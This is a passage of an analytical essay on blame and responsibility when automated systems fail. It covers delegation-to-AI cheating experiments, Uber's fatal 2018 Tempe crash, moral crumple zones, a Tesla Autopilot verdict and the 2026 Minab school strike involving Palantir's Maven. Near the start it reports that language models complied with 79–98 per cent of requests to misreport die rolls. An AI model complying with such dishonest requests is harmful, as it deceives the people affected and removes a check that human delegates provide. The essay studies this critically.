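These figures compare delegating with doing the task oneself, so they don't show whether people are more willing to cheat through a machine than through another person. To test that, Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both a human and an AI. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some dishonesty, with no clear difference between those for the human and those for the AI. In a similar experiment about reporting income for tax, participants asked machines to declare 82.9 per cent of the income and humans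 85.0 per cent.

None of the experiments gave participants a dial for controlling a human delegate, so they can't show whether the vague goal or the machine caused most of the cheating. Volkswagen's managers set targets for human engineers without asking how they would meet them. Carro and Lagnado's results make the vague goal more worrying, because the kind of instruction that made people more willing to cheat resembles the kind that made observers blame the person giving it less.

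The delegates' behaviour differed much more than the instructions they received. Human delegates carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the requests for full cheating, even though they lost money by refusing. In the die-roll task, the language models GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98 per cent of these requests, and Llama 3.3 with 79 per cent. An explicit ban on misreporting the rolls, added at the end of the user's instructions, reduced the models' compliance more than general reminders about honesty did.

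All four models are old, and current ones may behave differently. Still, an organisation that replaces employees with software loses people who might have refused. Robodebt's designers may have lost such people when they left out the compliance officer's search.

Delegation can also make people behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found this in a game where members of a group must each contribute money to avoid a shared loss. The effect may therefore depend on the task. Someone reporting die rolls gains by being vague about what the machine should do, but a group facing a shared loss may do better if each member commits to a plan in advance.

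A die-roll task involving 25 cents is also very different from a decision by a bank or a government department. In an organisation, one person may set the target, another configure the system and a third approve its use, so each has even less need to think of themselves as dishonest. But they may also face auditors, regulators and colleagues who object, none of whom took part in these experiments. Köbis and colleagues add that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. A manager can hint to an employee without leaving a record, but if the software keeps a log, an investigator can find out who set it to favour profit.

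## A fatal crash with a safety driver at the wheel

In the experiments by Awad and colleagues, when a human driver and an automated one both made mistakes, participants mostly blamed the human. Similarly, only the safety driver has a criminal conviction for a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a car that Uber was testing there hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Software was driving the car. The safety driver, Uber employee Rafaela Vasquez, sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency but was not watching the road. Uber was both developer and deployer, because it had built the software and decided where to test it.

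### What the software predicted

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates transport accidents in the United States. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from data that the car recorded. The car was travelling at 44 mph when its radar detected Herzberg about 107 metres ahead, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then had to classify her and predict where she would go:

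| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Switching between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
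| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where the object had been. It couldn't calculate a direction of travel from a single position, so it repeatedly treated Herzberg as a new, stationary object. When a classification lasted long enough for the software to predict her movement, it predicted that she would travel along the lane, as it did for vehicles and bicycles, but she was walking across it.

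Uber's self-driving software never classified the woman the car hit as a pedestrian. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Yet Uber trained its safety drivers to look out for jaywalkers, using motorised dummies on a closed course. Drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers on the road.

The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, because a false alarm might otherwise make the car brake violently. The driver was supposed to act during that second, but no alert told her that it had started. When it ended, even the hardest braking that Uber allowed could not have prevented the crash, and Uber had chosen not to let the software brake hard just to soften an impact. The car therefore sounded an alert and prepared to slow down gradually, 0.2 seconds before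 it hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

By a rough calculation, the car was 22 metres from the point of impact when the software predicted the collision. Braking at Uber's permitted maximum over that distance would have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph. But a separate limit on how suddenly the car could brake would have kept the impact speed at about 35 mph. After the crash, Uber quadrupled that limit and removed the one-second wait.

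### The emergency brake that Uber switched off

The car was a Volvo XC90, which has its own emergency braking system for pedestrians. Uber had arranged for that system to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, because the systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

Volvo later ran 20 simulations of the crash with its own system switched on, varying Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The simulated car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and the simulations assumed that the car's sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the crash with a dummy on a closed course, and the same model of car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

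When Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash, it left the Volvo system on. Uber had changed the frequency of its own radars, and the two companies had worked out which braking command should take priority. The incompatibility had been a real engineering problem. Uber could have solved it before using public roads, or tested more slowly in the meantime, but it chose to rely on the driver.

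### What Vasquez was doing

A camera inside the car filmed Vasquez looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. She had put her phone there before setting off. Her longest look away lasted 26.5 seconds, one lap before the crash on the same stretch of road. Records from a video service show that her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it.

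Vasquez told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere", according to Fox News. Four nights later, police drove the same car slowly towards an officer who wore dark clothes and held a bicycle at the roadside. The officer driving could see the stand-in from 194 metres away. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking or steering in time to avoid the crash.

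Vasquez's lawyers said that while the show played, she was looking at a messaging app that Uber's employees used. This is hard to rule out, because the phone was out of the camera's view. But Vasquez had told investigators that she was using the tablet on which drivers recorded the car's errors, and that her work phone was on the passenger seat. Data from the tablet showed that she had not touched it in the 19 minutes before the crash. If the lawyers were right, Uber would deserve more of the blame, because its own messages would have distracted its driver. Vasquez pleaded guilty, so no jury had to decide between these accounts.

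### How Uber supervised its drivers

Until autumn 2017 Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road while the other noted the software's errors on a laptop. Uber then replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two people. A second person could have spotted a hazard and would have discouraged the driver from watching television.

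Uber could still check on a driver through the camera in the car, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings unless somebody had reported a problem. Even from the few they watched, the company knew that drivers were using their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, supervisors identified 18 drivers who had broken the ban on using phones. Uber retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine.

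Investigators found no sign that anyone had looked at a recording of Vasquez before the crash. Uber had given her a bonus for her performance in the last quarter of 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative. The testing division had no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, handled safety on top of other duties.

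### Why people stop watching

Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. The NTSB attributes her distraction to automation complacency, which means watching an automated system less carefully than it requires, usually because it rarely fails. Researchers have found this complacency among air traffic controllers, pilots and people monitoring simulated industrial plants. People are worse at noticing failures when failures are rare, so improving the software can make its supervisor less reliable.

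Suppose a car needs its safety driver to intervene on one lap in 10,000, and the driver completes 2,000 laps a year. On average, the driver will wait five years for an emergency and then have a couple of seconds to respond. Until then, the driver's record will be the same whether or not they watch the road, unless somebody checks the camera footage.

When an alarm sounded nineteen minutes before the crash because the software was disengaging, Vasquez took the wheel three seconds later. But Herzberg's survival depended on Vasquez noticing, without any alarm, a danger that the software had missed. Even if the car had alerted her as soon as it predicted the collision, a three-second response would have come too late.

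Uber told its drivers to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and let them drive for up to four and a half hours before a required break. This approach depended on people being able to stay alert by deciding to. According to Streetsblog USA, Uber acknowledged that it had underestimated how hard the job would be. After the crash it brought back the second person, limited each driver to four hours at the wheel per shift, and installed cameras that alert the driver and a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds.

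Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, called the crash "predictable and avoidable" in a statement attached to the report, and accused Uber's managers of complacency as well. The cars had been performing well, so the company decided it did not need a second person in the car.

### The Board's causes and the prosecutors' decision

The NTSB determined that the "probable cause" was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software because she was distracted by her phone. It listed several contributing factors:

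- Uber had inadequate procedures for assessing risks, supervised its drivers ineffectively and did too little about automation complacency. The Board traced all of this to an inadequate safety culture.
- Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk, possibly because methamphetamine had impaired her judgement. Signs prohibited crossing there, although the central reservation had a brick pattern that looked like a path. The city later replaced it with rocks.
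- Arizona's transport department did not oversee the testing of automated vehicles sufficiently. A company that kept a person in the car needed no special permission.

The NTSB does not assign blame, so "probable cause" is not a finding about who was most at fault, even though this list puts the driver first. Its recommendations are a better guide to who could prevent another crash. The Board addressed all six to organisations: two to the federal road safety regulator, two to Arizona, one to an association of state vehicle authorities and one to Uber.

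Prosecutors did have to decide who was at fault, and they decided about Uber first. The local county attorney's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk, the chief prosecutor of another county. In March 2019, Polk found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and returned the case to the local office (Polk, 2019). She had reviewed the evidence collected by then, and proving that a company committed a crime is harder than showing that it managed safety badly. But the NTSB did not adopt its report, the fullest public account of Uber's failings, until eight months later.

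In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge imposed three years of supervised probation, The Independent reported. Uber received no criminal punishment. It had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash and closed its testing programme in Arizona, Fortune reported in March 2019.

### Moral crumple zones

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) takes its name from the part of a car that collapses in a collision to protect the people inside. An operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails protects the technology's reputation and, with it, the people who designed and managed the technology. Nobody has to plan this, since it can result from how engineers divide the work and how journalists report the accident.

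Elish's earliest case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Workers trying to clear a blocked pipe accidentally stopped the flow of cooling water. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, but a relief valve stuck open and water drained out. The backup supply was blocked because someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed that they were closed. The operators also had no direct reading of the water level, so they inferred it from another tank. Because that tank was full, they concluded that there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted.

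Turning off the pumps made the accident much worse, and newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission criticised the plant's management and the control room's design, but also wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been minor. In Elish's account, the operators appear responsible for those failures, although managers had known about the blockages for weeks and chosen not to shut down the reactor. Engineers had also made a human error by giving the operators a misleading display.

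The other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly by hand. One of them pulled the nose up, and the wings lost lift (a stall). The correct response was to push the nose down. But at one point the plane was tilted so steeply that the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot began to lower the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned.

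The two junior pilots had spent most of their careers watching automated systems fly, so they had little practice for this emergency. Airbus knew that these sensors could ice up and had started to replace them, but this plane still had the old ones. The French investigators listed several causes, including the crew's training and the design of the warnings, while American headlines focused on the pilots.

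Elish links this to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the software has still met its standard, so the failure can only be the pilot's. US aviation rules also make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flight the computer controls.

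Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the press blamed the computer. According to Elish, the technicians escaped blame because they could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and because the public heard about the accidents only after months of inquiries had pointed to the manufacturer. A moral crumple zone is more likely to form in the first days after a widely reported accident, when the public can see the operator but not the engineering evidence.

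Television stations repeatedly showed the video of Vasquez, the safety driver, looking down and then gasping. Within days, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault and that Vasquez could face charges.

### How much of the blame was hers?

Vasquez is a weaker example of a moral crumple zone than the operators at Three Mile Island. They were trying to do their job with false information, whereas she had a clear view of the road and working brakes. She had accepted a job that consisted mainly of watching the road. Uber had trained her for three weeks, and using a phone at the wheel was grounds for dismissal.

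Automation complacency explains why attention drifts during a long, uneventful drive, but it only partly excuses Vasquez. The show began streaming at 9:16 p.m., a few minutes before the car reached a public road, so she had apparently decided in advance that she would not need to watch the road continuously. Those 73 uneventful laps may explain the decision, but most people would still blame a lifeguard who brought a television to work because the pool was usually quiet.

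This supports Vasquez's conviction for endangerment and a substantial share of the blame for Herzberg's death, though hardly more than half. She could have prevented the crash by looking up, but Uber could also have prevented it by keeping the Volvo's automatic braking on, leaving a second person in the car or checking the recordings of its drivers. Each of these measures would also have protected people from Uber's other test cars. Uber had already caught 18 drivers with their phones, so it could foresee that another would do the same, and because it relied on one person as its last safeguard, it had a responsibility to find out whether that person was watching.

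Critics of blaming AI often insist that a human is always responsible. In Tempe that principle did little to expose Uber's responsibility, because naming Vasquez satisfied it. "The driver wasn't watching" was a better defence for the company than "the software failed" would have been, since Uber had written the software. It was also true, and so harder to challenge than a story about a rogue machine. The same problem can arise wherever an organisation requires a person to supervise software, such as when an officer must approve targets that a military system recommends.

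### A jury that divided the fault

A civil jury can divide responsibility in a way that the criminal case against Vasquez did not. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers within a lane and adjusts the car's speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle with two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

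Tesla argued that McGee was entirely at fault, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025). On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 33 per cent of the fault to Tesla and 67 per cent to McGee. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), Tesla owes $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million in compensation to Angulo, and $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. The compensation covers Tesla's 33 per cent share of about $129 million in losses.

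McGee behaved much like Vasquez, but Tesla had much less control over him than Uber had over her. He was a customer in his own car, with no supervisor and no three-week training course. If a manufacturer can bear a third of the fault for a customer's distraction, Uber should probably bear more for an employee's. The comparison is limited because one jury's percentage reflects the evidence at one trial, and another jury might have chosen a different figure.

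Tesla also had reason to expect inattentive drivers. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the NTSB recommended that manufacturers of such systems find better ways to detect when drivers stop paying attention. Elish quotes Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, introducing an earlier version of the steering software in 2015. Musk said it was "almost to the point where you can take your hands off", but that drivers must keep their hands on the wheel and could not abdicate responsibility. Customers who believed the software was that capable would be more likely to ignore his warning.

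Later that month Tesla's lawyers asked Judge Beth Bloom to throw out the verdict, as Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025) reported. Bloom upheld it in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" the jury's decision. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida.

Several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla in July. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that there is no basis for punishing the company when the jury found the driver primarily responsible. This does not follow, because punitive damages depend on how badly a defendant behaved, and a company can behave very badly while someone else behaves worse. The foundation's other argument, that nothing Tesla did was reprehensible, would defeat the award if the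 court accepted it. A coalition led by the US Chamber of Commerce objects that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry.

Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to overturn the verdict or else cap the punitive damages at three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The cap would reduce the punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million if the court counts only Tesla's share of the compensation. If it counts the victims' full losses, the $200 million is already well below the cap. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending, and the court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

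## The bombing of a school in Minab

Uber relied on one person to catch its software's mistakes. Similarly, when the US military chooses what to bomb, software helps find and rank targets and officers approve them. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war that the United States and Israel launched against Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab during morning classes. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Palantir developed the targeting software, the Maven Smart System, and the US military deployed it.

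### The school and the dead

The school's building once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, one of Iran's armed forces. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a fence went up between the two sometime between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers came down, and the building gained three public entrances, a sports field, and blue and pink walls. Air Force Times notes that the school also had its own website. But the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies the US military with intelligence, still listed the building as part of the base. Officers at Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, reportedly set the target coordinates from that record without checking that it was current.

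A fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council found that the building was "the intended point of impact", which rules out a stray missile. *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026), published by the activist site YAC News, quotes the mission's report and describes one missile hitting the lower floor and, after a brief interval, another hitting the upper floor, where children had moved. Just Security reports that there were three strikes and that the children were in a prayer room when the second one hit.

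The number of deaths is still uncertain. In March, Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 and Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, at least 175. In May, Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) put the figure at about 180. In September, the UN mission reported at least 156. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives 156 dead, including 120 children.

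Iranian state media reported 168 child and 14 adult victims, according to Egypt Independent. The number of children is hard to reconcile with later counts of about 120. OHCHR's *Statement by UN Human Rights Chief Volker Türk* (2026) gives 168 as the total number of pupils, teachers and other victims, so someone may have mistaken the total for the number of children.

### What Maven does

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, and its first task was to sort through more drone footage than analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018, as CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* recounts, after thousands of its employees objected. Palantir took over. Kevin Baker describes the resulting system in Artificial Bureaucracy's *Kill Chain*, an essay based on product demonstrations and other public material:

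1. Maven puts satellite images, radar, drone footage and other intelligence on one map. Operators used to move this information by hand between eight or nine separate systems.
2. Image-recognition programs mark possible targets and attach a confidence score to each. An operator can turn a mark into a formal detection with three clicks.
3. The target moves across the screen from column to column as staff complete each stage of the review.
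4. Maven ranks the available weapons and the aircraft or ships that could deliver them. An officer picks an option and, depending on who is using the system, either sends it to another officer for approval or passes it on for execution.

Maven is therefore a decision-support system, unlike the weapons that governments have discussed restricting by treaty, which select and attack targets without a person's approval.

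Targeting also takes far fewer people with Maven. About 2,000 people handled targeting for the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and in later exercises 20 soldiers with Maven handled the same volume. By 2024 the army's stated goal was 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. Each member of a team of 20 would have to make 50 decisions an hour, or one every 72 seconds.

Palantir added language models to this system only in late 2024. The models summarise documents and let staff ask questions in ordinary language. The model in use was Anthropic's Claude. Baker maintains that neither Claude nor any other language model detects targets or matches weapons to them. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers. But The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says that Claude, embedded in Maven, suggested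 about 1,000 targets on the first day.

These descriptions conflict, perhaps because people credit Claude with whatever Maven produces. A summary of intelligence reports may draw an officer's attention to a place without recommending an attack. In any case, nobody needed a language model to find the building in Minab, which had been on a target list for years, according to a former senior defence official.

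### Five explanations in seven months

President Trump first blamed Iran, which has no Tomahawk missiles, the type that hit the school. Many other people suspected Claude. The Pentagon had been quarrelling with Anthropic in public, and American forces had reportedly used Claude when they captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. On 12 March more than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon whether AI, including Maven, had identified the school as a target. Forty-six Democratic senators had sent a similar letter a few days earlier.

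By then the military's preliminary inquiry had found that the United States was responsible and that the DIA's information was out of date. Investigators had considered whether AI was to blame, but officials doubted that new technology had caused the error, according to a New York Times story that the Oman Observer reprinted as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*.

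A week later Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, drew a stronger conclusion from interviews with former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. The base was a "deliberate target", meaning staff had selected it in advance, and it had probably come from a list the military had built up over decades. Military lawyers examine that list, and reviewers look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. A reviewer who notices something odd can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images. Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone had done so.

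Albergotti also argues that AI would probably have avoided the error, since even an internet search could have found the school. This may be true of a well-designed system, but it isn't evidence about the system the military was using. Albergotti's sources blamed the thousands of staff who gather intelligence and study photographs, but those staff had no say in how fast the campaign went.

At least one of those analysts noticed the changes at the site and flagged them in 2019, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder. The note never reached the people choosing targets, partly because the military's systems did not exchange information. Maven is meant to bring separate systems together. "Human error" is a poor description of this failure, because a person had corrected the mistake seven years before the strike and the organisation failed to pass the correction on.

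In September, Bloomberg reported on an unreleased Pentagon review. According to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026), the review found that outdated intelligence, cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and reliance on Maven had contributed to the strike. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter article, adds that Bloomberg's sources were officials involved in the review, and that staff had used the AI system for work that once took human analysts hours.

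Both headlines are examples of AI framing. They blame the bombing on only one of its several causes, and they present the findings of an unpublished review as a statement by the Pentagon. The articles themselves are more balanced, since both also mention the old intelligence and the staff cuts.

The September findings and what officials said in March may both be right, though they seem to conflict. The officials traced the error to an old database entry. The review also examined why nobody caught it. Just Security had suggested in the spring that if Maven took in the DIA's old labels without a way of checking them, it did not create the error but "may have laundered it into the strike package". An officer who sees a building on a modern screen, among hundreds of other targets, may assume that somebody has confirmed what it is.

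### What the Pentagon and the companies have said

The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by 26 November, when O'Connor's article appeared. According to Egypt Independent, investigators gave their findings to CENTCOM in April, and an official attributed the later delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. In May the head of CENTCOM, Admiral Brad Cooper, told lawmakers that the inquiry was "coming to an end". In July the Associated Press noted in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) that the administration had not directly accepted blame or released any findings. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reported that the military had also put off a separate review of the intelligence.

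Some of this delay may be legitimate. *Yes, the Minab school case investigation is "complex"* (2026) defends Cooper, who had used that word to lawmakers, and complains that critics were alleging war crimes without key facts. The Pentagon could best answer those critics by releasing the facts. The piece also repeats Cooper's description of the school as a building on an active cruise missile base, which is misleading because a wall had separated the school from the base for about ten years, and the UN mission found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes.

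Cooper had been more forthcoming about AI when the war seemed to be going well. Less than two weeks after it began, he praised a "variety of advanced AI tools" that helped American leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Around the same time, officials told reporters that new technology had probably not caused the error in Minab. Those statements are compatible, but together they credit the software for some of the success without blaming it for the failure.

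Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely performed as programmed. This defence is narrow, because Maven can work exactly as designed and still leave its users badly placed to notice a mistake. The same is true of the autopilots that Elish discusses, which meet their standard as long as they hand over to the pilot in time.

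Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web. If Anthropic doesn't know how the military used its model, it can't rule out that Claude contributed, and it can't fix whatever went wrong.

### Does "an AI problem" give people a place to hide?

Baker published *Kill Chain* in March, during the argument about Claude. The title is the military's term for the steps between detecting something and destroying it. Baker borrows the scholar Morgan Ames's idea of a "charismatic" technology, one that attracts attention and credit that belong to the things around it. In Baker's view, language models had become so charismatic that people argued about whether a chatbot had hallucinated and ignored the system that was running the campaign.

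The essay argues more broadly that an organisation following written procedures still needs people who notice when a procedure doesn't fit the case. Their discussions and second thoughts look like delay from the outside. The reformers who built Maven removed that delay, and with it much of the opportunity to notice that a base had become a school. People chose to do this, and Baker writes that calling the result an "AI problem" gives them "a place to hide".

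Baker is right about Claude. No report has shown that it selected the school, and Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), an interview with the legal researcher Marta Bo, concludes that Claude was unlikely to be the main cause. The September reports also support Baker's emphasis on decisions by people. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes a programme, launched in 2022, that called for planners to map where civilians were in real time before an attack. The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was making "lethality" a priority. Current and former officials told Allam that keeping it would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the following year.

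But according to those reports, the software also contributed to the bombing, so it is harder to dismiss the phrase "AI problem" altogether. If staff trusted Maven when they should have checked a photograph, restoring the old staff numbers won't be enough without also changing what Maven shows its users or how far they are allowed to rely on it. Baker could accept this, since the essay blames Maven's effect on the process from the start. The phrase does harm when people use it to end the discussion. An investigator who asks why the staff trusted Maven will soon ask who bought it, who trained them to use it and who decided how many of them there should be.

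The evidence about speed is more mixed. Baker's own best historical example is the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, nearly two decades before Project Maven. The CIA had a street address for a Yugoslav government office and tried to locate it using three outdated maps. The embassy had recently moved to a site 440 metres from that office. The State Department knew about the move, but the military's database did not include it. Each review relied on the one before, so a single mistake seemed to have been confirmed by several people. An analyst phoned headquarters with doubts on the night of the attack, but the attack went ahead and killed three journalists. The similarity to Minab, including the unheeded analyst, suggests that a military can make this error without fast software.

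By contrast, Baker cites a study of the air war over Iraq in 2003. British officers, who were more cautious and had stricter rules, led some of the shifts that directed urgent strikes. Those shifts had no friendly-fire incidents and caused no significant harm to civilians. This suggests that a slower pace helped, but the stricter rules may have made the difference instead.

The 72-second figure is also a goal from an exercise, and nobody has published how long anyone spent on the school. The school was a fixed building that had been on a list for years, so there was plenty of time to check it before the war. Speed probably mattered most at the end of the process. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the former State Department official Steven Feldstein told O'Connor that operators' time to review such targets is "exceedingly small". People are unlikely to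 notice a mistake in a list that long.

Baker goes too far in claiming that the argument about AI displaced the question of whether the strike was a war crime. The House Democrats who asked about Maven also asked whether the Pentagon would investigate the attack as a possible war crime. On the same day, Human Rights Watch (2026) said that the violation "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake". Several lawyers had published analyses by the end of the month.

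The slogan "humans, not AI" can also obscure who is responsible. In March it directed attention to intelligence analysts and away from the people who had set the pace and cut the staff. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks the answer afterwards, whether a human or a machine produced it. Lewis added that military AI tools lack features that would help protect civilians because militaries rarely ask for them. That puts responsibility on the deployer, whether people blame humans or AI.

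### Distinction

The laws of war require attackers to distinguish between military objectives and civilian ones, and to attack only the former. The main text is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined it, but Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, considers its rules on attacking civilians binding on every state. A military objective must make an effective contribution to military action, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". The building may have met this definition in 2012 but did not in 2026. When in doubt, the attacker must presume that a school is civilian.

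Lawyers disagree about whether an honest mistake breaks this rule. Just Security treats the obligation as objective, so an attack on a school violates it on its face. Boothby also thinks the rule appears to have been breached. Opinio Juris' *The Iranian School Strike* (2026) finds a violation doubtful if the attackers believed in good faith that the building was part of the base. The US takes a middle position, accepting a good-faith belief only if it was reasonable.

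On the objective reading, AI makes no difference, because the building was a school whether a clerk, a database or an image-recognition program had labelled it a base. On the American reading, AI can matter, because a court would have to ask whether it was reasonable to believe what the software displayed. An officer who knew that Maven drew on old DIA records would have had less reason to believe it than one whose screen showed when the target was last confirmed.

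### Feasible precautions

Attackers must also do "everything feasible" to verify that a target is military, and take constant care to spare civilians. What is feasible depends on the time, information and resources available. A pilot under fire can do less than a planner with a month to prepare. These duties are separate from the rule of distinction, so an attacker who makes an honest mistake about the target can still breach them.

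There is wide agreement that the United States broke it. Opinio Juris calls a violation almost certain. The building could not move, its conversion was visible in unclassified satellite images, and the United States chose when the war began. According to Just Security, American doctrine similarly requires officers to validate targets against current intelligence from all sources rather than accept a label from a database. A military lawyer also reviews the targets, but a lawyer who received the same outdated record would have found nothing wrong with it.

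If an officer could have looked at the school after the first strike and stopped the second, the duty of constant care required the officer to do so. If the military had programmed the missiles in advance to arrive one after another, investigators need to ask why nobody left time to look between strikes.

AI affects this rule more than any other, and mostly to the deployer's disadvantage. Analysts once had to spend time comparing satellite images like those from 2012 and 2026, so a military with thousands of targets might have argued that it could not check them all. Software can now make such comparisons quickly, which makes it feasible to check more targets. Bo adds that platforms of this kind have functions that flag old data and prompt users to verify it. Failing to set up these functions properly would then be a breach in itself, even if every officer followed the instructions on the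 screen.

A military could argue that it had no time for checks because its software was producing so many targets. That argument should fail if the military itself chose the pace. It could also say that it had too few staff to map where civilians were. That would be harder for a court to reject, because which precautions are feasible depends partly on the resources available. But the government had those resources until it cut them in 2025. Lawfare argues that investigators should examine whether the cuts helped make the attack possible.

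### State responsibility

A state is responsible for violations by its armed forces, even if no individual committed a crime. Additional Protocol I explicitly establishes this responsibility and requires the state to pay compensation where the case demands it. If the strike broke the rule on precautions, as most of these lawyers believe, the United States is responsible for the violation.

A state is still responsible for an attack if it used AI to carry it out. American officers chose to use Maven, approved the target and launched the missiles, so the United States cannot treat the software as a separate party, just as Air Canada could not treat its chatbot as one. If Palantir's product was defective, that is for Palantir and its customer to resolve.

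Enforcing this responsibility is much harder than establishing it. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that the mission urged both the United States and Iran to compensate their victims fully, but such a mission cannot order anyone to pay. States also have a duty to investigate credible allegations of serious violations. Just Security concludes that a "publicly disclosed investigation" is a legal requirement. The rules it cites clearly require an investigation but are less explicit about publishing it. AI may make the duty to investigate harder to fulfil. Bo warns that unless a system records each step, investigators may be unable to reconstruct why it produced a particular recommendation.

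### Intent and recklessness

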